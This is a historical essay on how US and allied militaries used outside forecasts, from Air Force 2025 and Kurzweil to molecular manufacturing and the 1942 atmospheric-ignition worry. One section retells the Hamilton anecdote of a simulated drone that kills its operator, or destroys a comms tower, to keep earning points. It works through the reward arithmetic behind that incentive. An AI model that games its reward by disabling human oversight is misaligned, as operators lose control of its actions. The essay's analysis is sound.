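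Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force 2025* (1996) describes how the officers chose three uncertainties: whether the United States would look outward or inward, how fast technology would advance and spread, and whether a few powers or many would dominate. They combined the answers into a range of futures and wrote a plausible history for each of the most stressful ones. In "Zaibatsu", a few corporations run the world and the military struggles to justify its existence. In "King Khan", China leads an Asian superpower while the United States resembles Britain after it lost its empire. The team then scored 43 imagined systems in each future and picked ten that seemed valuable in all of them. These included uninhabited combat aircraft, lasers in orbit, and "attack microbots" a millimeter across that would swarm over a tank column.

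Looking for systems that help in every future is sensible when nobody knows which one will happen. But the team was comparing hypothetical systems in invented futures, so the rankings depended on the judgment of the people who set the weights. The team admitted that developing most of the ten systems would be premature, and recommended investing in underlying fields such as high-performance computing and advanced materials.

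Some of the study looks prescient now that 2025 has passed. Fogleman had requested an extra scenario, set in 2015, in which Russia tries to seize and absorb Ukraine. Russia took Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. The team also debated whether the Air Force should spin off a Space Force, which Congress created in 2019. Uncrewed aircraft have become central to war. But no air force has swarms of attack microbots or a piloted spaceplane that reaches orbit in one stage. The team expected no upgrades to intercontinental missiles, but the United States is now developing a replacement for its whole land-based force. Lieutenant General Jay Kelley, who led Air University during the study, thought that most major battles might take place off the Earth's surface, but the armies in Ukraine are fighting over trenches and towns.

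The colonel in charge had said that these were not the most likely futures, so it would be unfair to grade them as predictions, and equally unfair to count only the hits as foresight. The study also did not commit the Air Force to anything. *Executive Summary* (Kelley, 1996) included a disclaimer that the authors had worked in a school environment of academic freedom.

Fogleman, who had ordered the study, did not fully accept its results. In June 2000, after he had retired, he told a conference in Washington that he saw little sense in dropping conventional weapons from an uninhabited aircraft, although the study's top ten had included one carrying precision munitions. The following year, Predator drones were firing missiles in Afghanistan. Fogleman also doubted that anyone would build a new bomber in the coming decades, but the B-21 flew in 2023.

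### Out of the Box

The Washington conference, Out of the Box, was meant to bring officers and scientists together to discuss war in 2025. Sponsors included DARPA, the Army, the research offices of the Navy and Air Force, and IBM. Admiral Harold Gehman, the head of Joint Forces Command, said it was necessary because whenever he put twenty colonels and captains in a room and asked what to work on, they all chose near-term technological fixes. He had therefore drawn up a grid with near, middle and far columns and made his command work on every box. Nanotechnology, genetics and advanced robotics were in the far column.

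The organizers' summary, the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Out Of The Box And Into The Future*, suggests that the conference struggled with the same habit. Relatively few officers attended the science panels, and the organizers called this "an opportunity lost for dialogue". Attendees at the materials panel noticed that military participants tended to see new machines as aids to soldiers, while scientists saw them as replacements. Speakers also disagreed about whether the United States would face equal rivals. The writer Ralph Peters said that none would appear "in our lifetime", while NASA's Dennis Bushnell, speaking at lunch the same day, predicted many potential peers.

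Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher at Xerox, told the conference that molecular manufacturing, with machines that might eventually copy themselves, would matter more than the atomic bomb. (Admiral David Jeremiah, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had compared the technology with nuclear weapons in a 1995 speech.) His example of the danger was "gray goo", a self-copying dust that absorbs sunlight until it blocks out the sun. Merkle said that optimists expected the technology in 30 years and pessimists in ten, implying that a later arrival would be better. He thought countermeasures were conceivable and wanted a study of whether such manufacturing was feasible.

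The novelist David Brin, who spoke at the dinner, had noticed that the conference papers contained words like "robot", "artificial intelligence" and "nano-technology", which he had not seen in defense reports five or six years earlier. He worried about what would happen if the share of angry people stayed the same while each gained access to far more destructive tools. His remedy was an open society in which critics find mistakes quickly.

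Much of the discussion at this conference on the far future was about money. Academics complained that cuts in defense funding were endangering their fields, and Congressman Curt Weldon asked the audience to help persuade Americans that research was the most important investment they could make. The organizers planned to publicize the forecasts by briefing Congress in September, holding hearings and issuing the proceedings on CD-ROM, but one attendee wrote that somebody from the military still needed to work out how to apply the advances.

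### Kurzweil and the Army

The Army held its own science conference every two years in Orlando, under the assistant secretary responsible for buying its equipment. Scientific American's *Future Combat, Part 1* reports that the December 2002 conference had a practical theme: 1,161 scientists and technologists heard about Future Combat Systems, a planned family of light, networked vehicles. The Army had considered 547 technologies for it and kept 100 that served its priorities, such as a common chassis and a fairly large gun. Although the Army had funding for the technologies it selected, it cancelled the program in 2009 after spending roughly $18 billion.

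Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting that machines would surpass human intelligence, gave a keynote at the next conference, on 29 November 2004. He had been writing about computers and war since at least 1993. *Kurzweil forecasts replacement of computers by 2010* (2004) reports his prediction that electronics worn in clothes or glasses, projecting images onto the retina, would replace computers by 2010. In an interview for *Robot wars* (Ball, 2005), he said that machines would match human intelligence within 25 years, and that in 20 years a commander would tell a swarm of weapons to "Take that hill" and leave the tactics to the machines. He was wrong about computers being replaced by 2010, and about swarms of nanoengineered devices being able to carry out attacks within a decade. His forecast about machine intelligence, which sounded the wildest in 2004, has held up much better.

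According to Shachtman's *Army Wages War on Modern Menaces* (2004), Kurzweil also warned the audience of about 1,400 that engineered pathogens were becoming "the real existential threat we face". He most feared a virus that spread like a cold but incubated for years before it struck. He wanted a national effort costing tens of billions of dollars to identify and defeat new viruses within days, much as programmers deal with computer viruses.

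Major General Lester Martinez-Lopez, who ran the Army's medical research command, was also extremely concerned about engineered agents, and his researchers had tested more than 200,000 drugs and chemicals against the SARS virus in four months. But he thought that studying familiar germs such as anthrax and smallpox was already creating a "flexible infrastructure" for dealing with new ones, so he could accept the danger without changing his program. He may have been right, since skills carry over from one pathogen to another, though Kurzweil was asking for something much larger.

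By his own account, Kurzweil was also one of five members of an Army Science Advisory Group, which advised on research priorities. Its advice was confidential, so outsiders cannot compare it with what the Army funded. When he discussed the Army's plans in public, he mostly described existing ones, including Future Combat Systems, and cited the Army's director of research. Some of the influence may therefore have run from the Army to Kurzweil.

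The general idea of accelerating technology spread more visibly than any particular forecast. In *Emerging Technologies and Exponential Change*, an Army journal article, Nygren (2002) argued that exponential change required the service to transform itself continuously. A later commentary in War Room, the Army War College's online magazine, used Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns" to argue for a bolder approach to AI. It repeated his estimate that technology advanced "1 million times" between 2000 and 2007, a figure nobody can check because it has no unit.

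Officials also learned to fear looking like the skeptics of the past. *Army Science & Technology* (Killion, 2009), a presentation to industry by the Army's chief scientist, Thomas Killion, began with a list of famous mistakes, including Lord Kelvin's view that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible. At least two of the quotations, from the heads of IBM and Microsoft, are probably apocryphal. Every example was of someone expecting too little, although Killion had commissioned the review of STAR21 and knew that enthusiasts err too. The audience might have drawn the opposite lesson from a list of failed promises, such as the hafnium bomb.

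In Common Dreams' *Future Shock Army Science Conference* (2009), a reporter went to the conference in Orlando hoping for "a peek at the next 50 years of war-making" but found little that was spectacular.

### Contests and commissioned stories

The Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC) made such invitations routine in 2015 with its Mad Scientist program. Its intelligence staff organized two-day conferences, often at universities, and an online speaker series. One invited speaker, quoted in MilitarySpot's *Carderock's Mad Scientist 2016 Tells Army Culture Affects Future*, called the name a hook to interest big thinkers. At Georgetown University in 2016, TRADOC's commander, General David Perkins, asked participants to describe the future, not predict it. He wanted them to understand what might vary without "hardwiring" a solution.

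That November, TRADOC opened a science fiction contest about warfare between 2030 and 2050. Anyone could enter, and TRADOC asked for unorthodox ideas "outside of what the Army is already considering" in its *Mad Scientist Writing Competition Flyer*. The winner would present the story at a conference, with expenses paid, and have it made into a short video. A later contest drew more than 75 stories, according to Small Wars Journal's *Takeaways from the Mad Scientist Science Fiction Writing Contest 2019* (2019).

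The Army has claimed that the program's major events "informed science and technology investments, confirmed human dimension initiatives" and identified subjects for further study (TRADOC, 2018). The statement doesn't specify which investments changed or by how much. The word "confirmed" may suggest that people came away more certain of plans they already had.

In 2019 the French armed forces ministry's Defense Innovation Agency announced the Red Team Défense, a program that hired about ten novelists, illustrators and other creative people to imagine threats to France between 2030 and 2060. They worked with scientists and officers, and PSL, a Paris university, ran the program under contract. One story concerned a nation of pirates, and another a society whose members live in personalized digital bubbles and no longer share a common reality. The ministry published some of this material, kept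 the more sensitive parts secret and ended the program in 2023. Emmanuel Chiva, who led the agency when the project began, became head of French arms procurement in 2022. He knew the scenarios and had the power to buy weapons, but this does not show that the scenarios led to any purchases.

The best argument for such exercises is that ordinary planning has blind spots. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks blamed a failure of imagination and wanted the government to imagine threats routinely. STAR21's panels of defense researchers had failed to foresee the World Wide Web, and Gehman's colonels would not look beyond the near term unless he made them. An outsider can also raise a subject that an ambitious officer would be embarrassed to bring up. Fiction has occasionally affected policy directly, as when the film *WarGames* prompted Reagan to ask about computer security.

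An exercise can widen participants' imaginations without changing their decisions. Organizers rarely record what participants would have done without it, and they usually measure success by attendance or the number of stories produced. Writers also need a plot, so they tend to favor enemies and sudden disasters over slow changes.

Good storytelling can also distort judgment. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, because every case of the second is also a case of the first, yet the forecasters gave it roughly three times the probability. A detailed scenario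 is therefore useful for working out how to respond to a danger, but a poor guide to how likely the danger is. An office could get more from its novelists by writing down, before and after reading their stories, which purchases or rules the stories might change.

### The drone that turned on its operator

On 23 and 24 May 2023 the Royal Aeronautical Society held a conference in London on the future of air and space combat. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described there a simulated drone whose job was to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, subject to a human operator's approval. In his account, the drone had learned in training to prioritize destroying the sites, and when the operator forbade a strike, it killed the operator. After its trainers taught it not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to reach it.

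A simple example shows why the story is plausible. Suppose a drone earns ten points for each site it destroys, and its operator vetoes three of every ten strikes. Over ten possible strikes, the drone earns 70 points if it obeys and 100 if it silences the operator. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator reduces that 100 to 50. But destroying the communication tower carries no penalty and earns the full 100, so the drone still has an incentive to escape control.

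The story also depends on some questionable engineering. The drone must have learned that the operator or the tower was lowering its score, and it must be able to attack them. Most importantly, it must be able to fire when it receives no instructions. If the weapon stays locked until approval arrives, cutting the link prevents the drone from scoring at all.

The society included the talk in an online summary of the conference, which attracted little attention for several days. Around 1 June people began sharing the passage on social media, and news outlets ran headlines about an AI drone that had "killed" its operator in a test. Many readers missed the word "simulated". An Air Force spokeswoman told the news site Insider that the service had conducted no such simulation and that Hamilton had meant his remarks as an anecdote. On 2 June the society added a correction. Hamilton said he "mis-spoke"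 and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

His last point was reasonable, since an argument about incentives does not need a simulation to support it. But he had presented the argument as a simulation result, and the denial made it easy to dismiss the argument along with the result. Hamilton had wanted people to discuss the ethics of AI, and a very large number did for a few days. The Pentagon had revised its directive on autonomous weapons in January, four months before he spoke.

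## Nanotechnology: what the military funded and what it set aside

Molecular manufacturing, which Ralph Merkle presented to officers at the Out of the Box conference in 2000, received more attention than most forecasts that reached the Pentagon from outside. A retired admiral endorsed it, RAND studied it, and Congress ordered a scientific review that ended up evaluating it. Over the same years, the Defense Department spent more than a billion dollars on nanotechnology, but very little of it went to the machines Merkle described.

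### Drexler's proposal

Eric Drexler described the idea in a 1981 scientific paper and brought it to the public in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Chemists usually mix enormous numbers of molecules and let them collide at random. Drexler proposed machines called assemblers, which would hold reactive molecules and press them together at a chosen spot, so that a computer program could control where each piece went. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* compares the method to building with Lego blocks.

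*Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security* (Vandermolen, 2006), by a Navy intelligence officer, gives one of the clearer military accounts of how assemblers could build large objects. Vandermolen points out that a single assembler would need thousands of years to build anything large enough to see, so it would first have to build more assemblers, which would build more in turn. Once there were enough, they would all make tiny parts at the same time, and other machines would join these into larger parts. If the parts doubled in size at every stage, about 30 stages would take them from a few atoms to an object a meter across, because 2³⁰ is roughly a billion and there are a billion nanometers in a meter.

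Drexler first described assemblers as free-floating robots that could copy themselves, which led to fears that they would escape and spread as "gray goo". Drexler and others later preferred a sealed "nanofactory", whose machines could make more machines only with outside control and supplies. This would make an accident much less likely, but an owner could still multiply the machines on purpose.

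The machines' ability to multiply would matter most in war. A stock of machines that doubles every *T* minutes grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) in *t* minutes. If *T* were 15 minutes, which some enthusiasts thought possible, one gram of machines would become about a million metric tons in ten hours, given enough raw material and energy. A country could then replace its whole arsenal in days, and a rival would gain little advantage from the shipyards and aircraft plants it had built up over decades.

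### The admiral and the arms racer's dilemma

In November 1995 Admiral David Jeremiah, who had retired the year before as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke at a conference of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had cofounded. According to Stanford FSI's *Nano-tech*, he said that military uses of molecular manufacturing had "even greater potential than nuclear weapons" to change the world balance of power. He also worried that an "uninformed policy maker" might restrict the technology in a way that held back useful commercial work while people outside the restrictions gained "an irrevocable advantage".

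He was making a claim about capability, which explains his worry about restrictions. The speech shows that a very senior officer had heard the forecast and taken it seriously. It is weak evidence about the Pentagon, since he no longer worked there and was addressing people who already agreed with him.

In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), written for a Foresight conference, Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland argued that nanotechnology could bring disaster even if no country got a large lead. He expected several countries to get it at about the same time and thought this would make them more likely to fight.

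Gubrud's argument started with production. If weapons factories double their output every year, a country that starts a month late will be about 6 percent behind. If they double it every 15 minutes, a country that starts an hour late will be behind by a factor of 16. He thought governments would feel strong pressure to start building at the first sign that a rival had. The race would slow when each side ran short of matter and energy, perhaps within hours. Any lead might be brief, which would give the leader a reason to attack while it lasted and the other side a reason to fear an attack.

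If the two sides got through the buildup without fighting, their forces would be mixed together in the oceans and in orbit, in enormous numbers and at very short range. A coordinated attack could hit everywhere at once. Even an automatic counterattack would come slightly late, since the order could travel no faster than light, and this delay would matter more as the forces grew denser. Gubrud contrasted this with nuclear weapons, which had produced a stalemate because neither side could expect to win. Deep shelters, swarms of interceptors and insect-sized saboteurs might eventually weaken that stalemate, or governments might respond by building hundreds of thousands or millions of nuclear warheads.

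Gubrud then made much the same case for AI, and was one of the first people to use the term "artificial general intelligence". He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could be used for almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. They would not have to be conscious. In his view, people had limited the pace of the Cold War arms race, because even highly motivated engineers get tired, make mistakes and go home. A war machine that ran itself would have no such limit. AI alone could therefore lead to "essentially the same dilemmas", even if nobody ever built an assembler. He mentioned the fear that intelligent machines would escape human control, but he was more afraid of machines "committed to warfare" fighting each other.

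He wanted political remedies: a treaty banning weapons in space, continued nuclear disarmament, and agreements letting countries watch one another closely enough to see that nobody was preparing a huge buildup. He thought the world would ultimately need a single security system.

The argument depends heavily on the doubling time. If early machines took months to copy themselves, a rival could notice and respond, and a short delay would make little difference. Gubrud conceded that early systems would probably be slower and would need special facilities. He also thought large nuclear arsenals ought to deter an attack, although he doubted that leaders would stay calm. His argument was still a true hazard claim, because the harm would come from the competition itself.

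### RAND asks for a feasibility study

RAND had already studied the subject in *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing* (Nelson and Shipbaugh, 1995). In the abstract, Nelson and Shipbaugh declined to say whether the technology would work. They called the field too immature for a credible roadmap and thought that many of the concepts could not be judged without much basic and applied research. But they recommended a "careful and objective technology feasibility assessment", which might produce useful results along the way and would help prevent surprises from abroad.

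This advice was sensible and fairly inexpensive to follow, but Congress did not order such an assessment until 2003. In the meantime, *A Policy Framework for Developing a National Nanotechnology Program* (Smith, 1998) reports, RAND, the Defense Department and others called for more organization in nanotechnology research generally. In 2000 the government established the National Nanotechnology Initiative to organize this research. The Initiative covers almost any work with structures between about 1 and 100 nanometers, which can include stain-resistant coatings.

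### The Drexler–Smalley dispute

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, was a leading advocate of that initiative. He had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. He thought Drexler's assemblers were impossible, and in a 2001 article he gave two reasons. To control a reaction, a machine would need several tiny fingers to control all the atoms taking part, but the fingers would themselves be made of atoms and would be too fat to fit in the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

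The chemistry magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* published four letters between Drexler and Smalley in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler replied that he had never proposed the fingers Smalley criticized. He argued that when a tool holds a molecule, the molecule's own bonds keep its atoms together, so the machine only has to bring the right molecules together in the right position. Keeping other molecules away would prevent most unwanted reactions. He noted that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, already do precise chemistry without fingers.

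Smalley focused on the comparison with enzymes. He wrote that enzymes work in water and that life has never used them to make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. An assembler that relied on them could therefore make little beyond the materials of living things. If the assembler would work without water, Smalley argued, Drexler needed to explain a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

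Drexler answered that his nanofactories would contain no enzymes. They would have computers, conveyors and positioning arms, with spare parts to cope with failures. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes, and he thought precise positioning would extend what their methods could do. Smalley was unconvinced. He argued that reacting molecules have to pass through a particular series of arrangements involving many atoms at once, and that an arm pushing them together can't guide all of that motion, so it would usually produce the wrong reaction. An enzyme succeeds because it surrounds the molecules with a large, intricately shaped group of atoms. Smalley thought the list of reactions that would work reliably without such help was "very, very short".

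Drexler was right that "fat" and "sticky" fingers poorly described his proposal. But Smalley's last point was good, because it concerned particular reactions, and Drexler answered mainly with general principles and calculations. Experiments have shown that some reactions of this kind are possible. In 2003 researchers in Osaka used a microscope's tip to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others in, by mechanical contact alone. Nobody has yet found enough such reactions to run a factory.

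Both men were also concerned about policy. Drexler wrote that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to "unilateral disarmament", and that the belief that it was impossible had slowed American progress. Smalley believed that talk of dangerous nanobots threatened public support for research. In his last letter, he described speaking to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston and accused Drexler and his associates of having "scared our children". Children's fears had no bearing on whether the chemistry would work, but a Nobel laureate's impatience probably influenced officials deciding what to fund more than a technical book few people had read.

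### The 2006 review

Two days after the magazine printed the exchange, President Bush signed a law that authorized more nanotechnology research and required regular reviews of the program. According to The New Atlantis (2004), lawmakers who discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential had Drexler's version in mind, rather than products such as stain-free trousers. But the special study that Congress ordered was about "molecular self-assembly", according to the text reproduced by the National Academies.

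In self-assembly, molecules with suitable shapes and attractions arrange themselves, as they do in a growing crystal, without a machine to put them in place. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) easily established that this worked, since manufacturers already used it to make membranes and many other materials. The report then considered Drexler's more ambitious idea in a few pages.

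The reviewers wrote that the eventual range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency of molecular manufacturing systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", though they did not call such systems impossible. They also wrote that nobody could reliably predict the best research path. Theorists could calculate what a finished product might be like, but there seemed to be no experiments to support those calculations. The reviewers recommended funding researchers who could produce demonstrations and connect them to the theory.

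If each step of atom-by-atom assembly goes wrong with probability *p*, the chance of completing *N* steps without an error is (1 − *p*)^*N*. With one error per billion steps, a machine that placed a billion atoms would get them all right only about 37 percent of the time, and a single bacterium contains far more than a billion atoms. Drexler's designs included spare parts to allow for errors, but an engineer would need to know *p* to decide how many spares to include, and nobody had measured it.

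The verdict partly satisfied Drexler's supporters. In *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the Foresight Institute called the report "quite good" compared with earlier Washington reports, although the reviewers had described the theoretical work as "visionary engineering analysis". The following year the institute published its *Nanotechnology Roadmap* (2007). Participants included staff from Oak Ridge, Brookhaven and other national laboratories, so people inside government research were willing to discuss the subject, but no large program followed.

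### What the Defense Department bought

Funding had gone elsewhere well before the review. *Next Generation Nanotechnology Assembly Fabrication Methods* (Jovene, 2008), an Air War College paper, gives the following figures for federal nanotechnology research, with planned spending in the last row.

| Fiscal year | Defense Department ($ million) | All agencies ($ million) | Defense share |
|---|---|---|---|
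| 2000 | 70 | 270 | 26% |
| 2001 | 125 | 465 | 27% |
| 2002 | 224 | 697 | 32% |
| 2003 | 322 | 862 | 37% |
| 2004 | 315 | 961 | 33% |
| 2005 | 276 | 982 | 28% |

Over six years the Defense Department spent about $1.3 billion, a little under a third of the total, and from 2002 to 2004 it spent more than any other agency. The National Research Council explains that the National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinates research but does not award grants. Each agency funds its own projects and reports which ones count. The Defense Department's figure rose from $125 million to $322 million in two years. Some of that increase was probably new research, and some may have been existing research under a new name.

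The best-known military project was the Institute for Soldier Nanotechnologies, which the Army established at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2002 with $50 million over five years. The institute was supposed to develop lighter and better protection for soldiers. According to *Small Matters*, published by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, the institute's director, Edwin Thomas, spoke confidently about "battlesuit systems architectures" and materials that would assemble themselves. The institute received $10 million a year, only around 3 percent of what the Defense Department was spending on nanotechnology in 2003 and 2004.

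The complete battlesuit has not appeared, but the institute's researchers have since made fibers that detect light and sound, and have simulated how an explosion's pressure wave reaches the brain. One simulation, published in 2010, suggested that adding a face shield to a helmet would reduce the effect. Much of this useful work has little to do with assembling anything atom by atom.

DARPA came somewhat closer to Drexler's subject. It helped sponsor annual conferences on self-assembly, and in 2008 its Tip-Based Nanofabrication program and a Texas state fund gave nearly $10 million to a group led by Zyvex, a company whose founder had hoped to build assemblers. The group used a microscope's tip to remove hydrogen atoms from silicon, sometimes one at a time, so that new atoms would attach only where the hydrogen was missing. The method produced very precise patterns but was very slow. In 2015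 DARPA chose ten teams for another program, Atoms to Product, to find ways of joining nanoscale pieces into objects at least a millimeter across. This resembles one stage of Drexler's factory, but it did not involve machines that build more machines.

DARPA thus handled molecular manufacturing roughly as it had handled machine intelligence in the 1980s, by taking testable pieces out of a much larger forecast. Gubrud had expected something similar. In 1997 he wrote that without a compelling threat, skepticism would prevail and nanotechnology research would "have to prove its worth by providing immediate payoffs".

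### Chinese ant robots

A rival might have supplied the compelling threat, and some Chinese officers did write about nanotechnology weapons. An essay by Major General Sun Bailin, translated in *The Revolution in Military Affairs*, describes "ant robots" powered by sound. They would creep into an enemy's equipment, hide there for decades if necessary, and destroy it on command. Sun reported that specialists expected to make molecule-sized versions within 10 to 25 years. These might then copy themselves until there were enough to paralyze an enemy's forces.

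Sun also proposed putting 648 tiny satellites in orbit, 36 in each of 18 orbits, to watch the whole Earth continuously. This idea has held up best, as an American company, Planet, now uses well over a hundred small satellites to photograph most of the Earth's land every day. A "nanosatellite" can weigh up to about ten kilograms, so the name does not refer to nanometers. The 25 years forecast for the self-copying ants ended in the early 2020s, and none had been built.

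Sun's essay is poor evidence of a secret Chinese lead. Sun started from a 1993 RAND report about tiny electromechanical devices for the American military, and repeated RAND's warning that the United States was spending far less on them than Japan. He also wrote that Japan had already built a "molecular assembler", though nobody had built one. His essay then appeared in the United States in the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Chinese Views of Future Warfare*, edited by Michael Pillsbury. According to AFCEA, Pillsbury translated more than 100 Chinese books and articles in studies for the Office of Net Assessment. An American reader could have found Sun's essay alarming without realizing how much of it came from an American report.

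Pillsbury's collection also includes senior generals' writings, which don't mention the "military revolution" that interested writers like Sun. By 2017, according to The Strategy Bridge's *杀手锏 and 跨越发展* ("trump cards" and "leapfrogging"), China's main interests in new weapons were AI, quantum technology, hypersonic missiles and directed energy. The article adds that China was also likely to use nanotechnology.

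### The war colleges and arms control

American officers continued to forecast Drexler's version of nanotechnology in student papers and journals long after the research money had gone elsewhere. In *Small Security*, a National Defense University paper, Peterson and Egan (2002) wrote that people would soon combine individual atoms into microscopic machines that would replace many existing production processes. In *Nanotechnology*, an Air War College paper, Hauth (2010) expected Drexler's predictions to "have come to fruition" by 2035, with machines made from carbon-nanotube gears in widespread use. As of 2026, there is no sign of those gears outside computer simulations.

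Jovene was more careful. He expected chip manufacturers to develop new ways of making very small structures. He thought these methods would spread to other uses and might threaten the United States, and he advised the Air Force to track them. Both his paper and Hauth's say they do not represent official policy. Officers at a war college have time to read widely and need a subject for a paper, so these papers are better evidence of what interested them than of what the Air Force planned.

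Vandermolen was unusual in going beyond the forecast to propose new rules. He considered leaving the technology alone, banning it, or regulating it internationally. He thought doing nothing would invite an arms race. He also thought a ban would be almost impossible to verify, because molecular manufacturing would not need rare materials like uranium, and that poor countries would have excellent reasons to want the technology. So he favored a plan from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small think tank. An international organization would develop a secure nanofactory before anyone else did, then give away copies with built-in limits on what they could make. Countries that got cheap goods this way would have less reason to develop their own nanofactories.

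He admitted that every hacker in the world would try to break into the factories, and suggested that they self-destruct if anyone tampered with them. The plan also depends on the international organization winning a race while sharing its work among many governments and still keeping it secret. His evidence that the technology was possible was also weaker than he thought. He pointed out that trees turn dirt, water and sunlight into timber, but Smalley had never disputed that living things could do this.

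The German physicist Jürgen Altmann took a more practical approach in a 2006 book. He concentrated on military uses of nanotechnology that seemed likely within a couple of decades, and asked whether each would undermine existing treaties, make war more likely, or endanger people in peacetime. He had few objections to lighter materials or better computers, but he wanted a ban on very small mobile robots, which could be used for spying or assassination, and a moratorium on implants that alter healthy soldiers' bodies. A government could consider these limits without deciding whether Drexler was right. No treaty has adopted them, although Altmann helped found a committee in 2009 that campaigned for limits on military robots.

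### Good judgment or a new label?

Christine Peterson, who cofounded the Foresight Institute with Drexler, told AFCEA in 2005 that the national initiative consisted of "a bunch of professors who have renamed their old work nanotechnology". She said the work was not bad but would never produce the machines the military would need in 20 years. The New Atlantis complained that Congress had wanted at least some of the money to go to molecular manufacturing, but virtually all of it had gone to "far more mundane" research.

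Peterson and her institute wanted the money for a different project, so they had a reason to complain. But officials did keep some of Drexler's grand language after rejecting his machines. Vandermolen quotes a 2001 National Science Foundation report that said self-reproducing nanoscale robots might be "technically impossible", but also predicted that nanotechnology would "fundamentally transform science, technology, and society". Jeremiah had compared molecular manufacturing with nuclear weapons. *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* (Kosal 2014), a study with Pentagon funding, presents that comparison as one that proponents make about nanotechnology in general.

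The research was more than existing work under a new name. Kosal reports that companies were making nanomaterials by the ton and using them in electronics, medicines and protective coatings, but that the new class of weapons that would change the geopolitical landscape "remains to be realized". The institutions were right about timing. Thirty-one years after Jeremiah's speech, nobody has built an assembler, and a crash program in the 1990s would very likely have wasted billions.

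Drexler's defenders can argue, with some merit, that nobody built an assembler because nobody paid for it, and the absence of assemblers does not prove that they are impossible. Biochemists have made great progress on one route that Drexler suggested in 1981, designing new proteins, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. But those proteins mostly work in water, as Smalley would have expected. Japan, China and Europe all had large nanotechnology programs and would have gained enormously from an assembler, so American skepticism can't be the whole explanation.

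The institutions deserve less credit for how they reached their decision. RAND's proposed feasibility study would have cost very little in 1995. The government instead waited until it was spending about a billion dollars a year on nanotechnology. It then asked mainly about a different process and received a few pages on the one that Jeremiah had compared with nuclear weapons. Officials could have learned much more from a modest program of experiments on Smalley's list of reactions, whether or not Smalley was right.

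Gubrud's argument about war received even less attention than Drexler's chemistry. In 2014 Kosal still described the effects of nanotechnology on arms races and stability as open questions. An official who thought assemblers were impossible or very distant could reasonably ignore what would happen if two rival countries had them. But that was not a reason to ignore the part of Gubrud's paper about AI, which did not depend on assemblers.

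## Warnings of catastrophe: the atomic bomb, nuclear winter and computer security

Mark Gubrud's warning about molecular manufacturing was easy to put aside because it concerned machines that nobody had built. Other warnings have concerned weapons and computers that the armed forces already owned or were about to build. In 1942, physicists feared that an atomic bomb would set fire to the air, and they settled the matter among themselves. Engineers warned in 1967 that spies would break into military computers, and a presidential directive on the problem followed 17 years later. Climate scientists warned in 1983 that smoke from a nuclear war could freeze much of the world, but no such directive has followed.

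### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few theoretical physicists at Berkeley to work out how an atomic bomb might behave. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), they included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. Teller was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an atomic bomb would fuse deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, releasing far more energy. He asked whether the heat could also ignite the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can turn into other elements and release energy. If that energy made the neighboring air react too, the reaction might spread around the world.

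In a 1991 interview, transcribed by Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that Oppenheimer "got quite excited" and went to tell his superior, the physicist Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe did a calculation and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". He thought Teller was convinced very quickly, and Oppenheimer as soon as he returned.

Konopinski, Teller and a colleague later made a much fuller calculation at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Their report, LA-602, dates from 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, though Bethe insisted that the answer was clear before the test. They reasoned that, as in any fire, a hot region keeps burning only if it produces energy faster than it loses it.

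The energy would come from collisions between nitrogen nuclei. With *n* nuclei per unit volume, each nucleus produces energy at an average rate of ½*n*⟨*σv*⟩*Q*, where *v* is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, *σ* is the target area one presents to the other, and *Q* is the energy from one reaction. The brackets mean an average over all the speeds in the hot gas. Nobody had measured *σ* for nitrogen, so the physicists assumed the worst, that nuclei would react every time they touched. For *Q* they used 17.7 million electron volts (MeV), the yield of an especially energetic reaction.

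Energy would be lost mostly through radiation. Hot nuclei heat the electrons around them, and an electron gives off radiation when it swerves past a nucleus. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without heating anything nearby. Energy gains and losses both rise in proportion to air density, so density cancels out and whether gains exceed losses depends on temperature.

The physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". As long as it is above 1, the hot air cools and the fire goes out. The factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, but they found it "disquieting" that it fell to about 1.6 at just over 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

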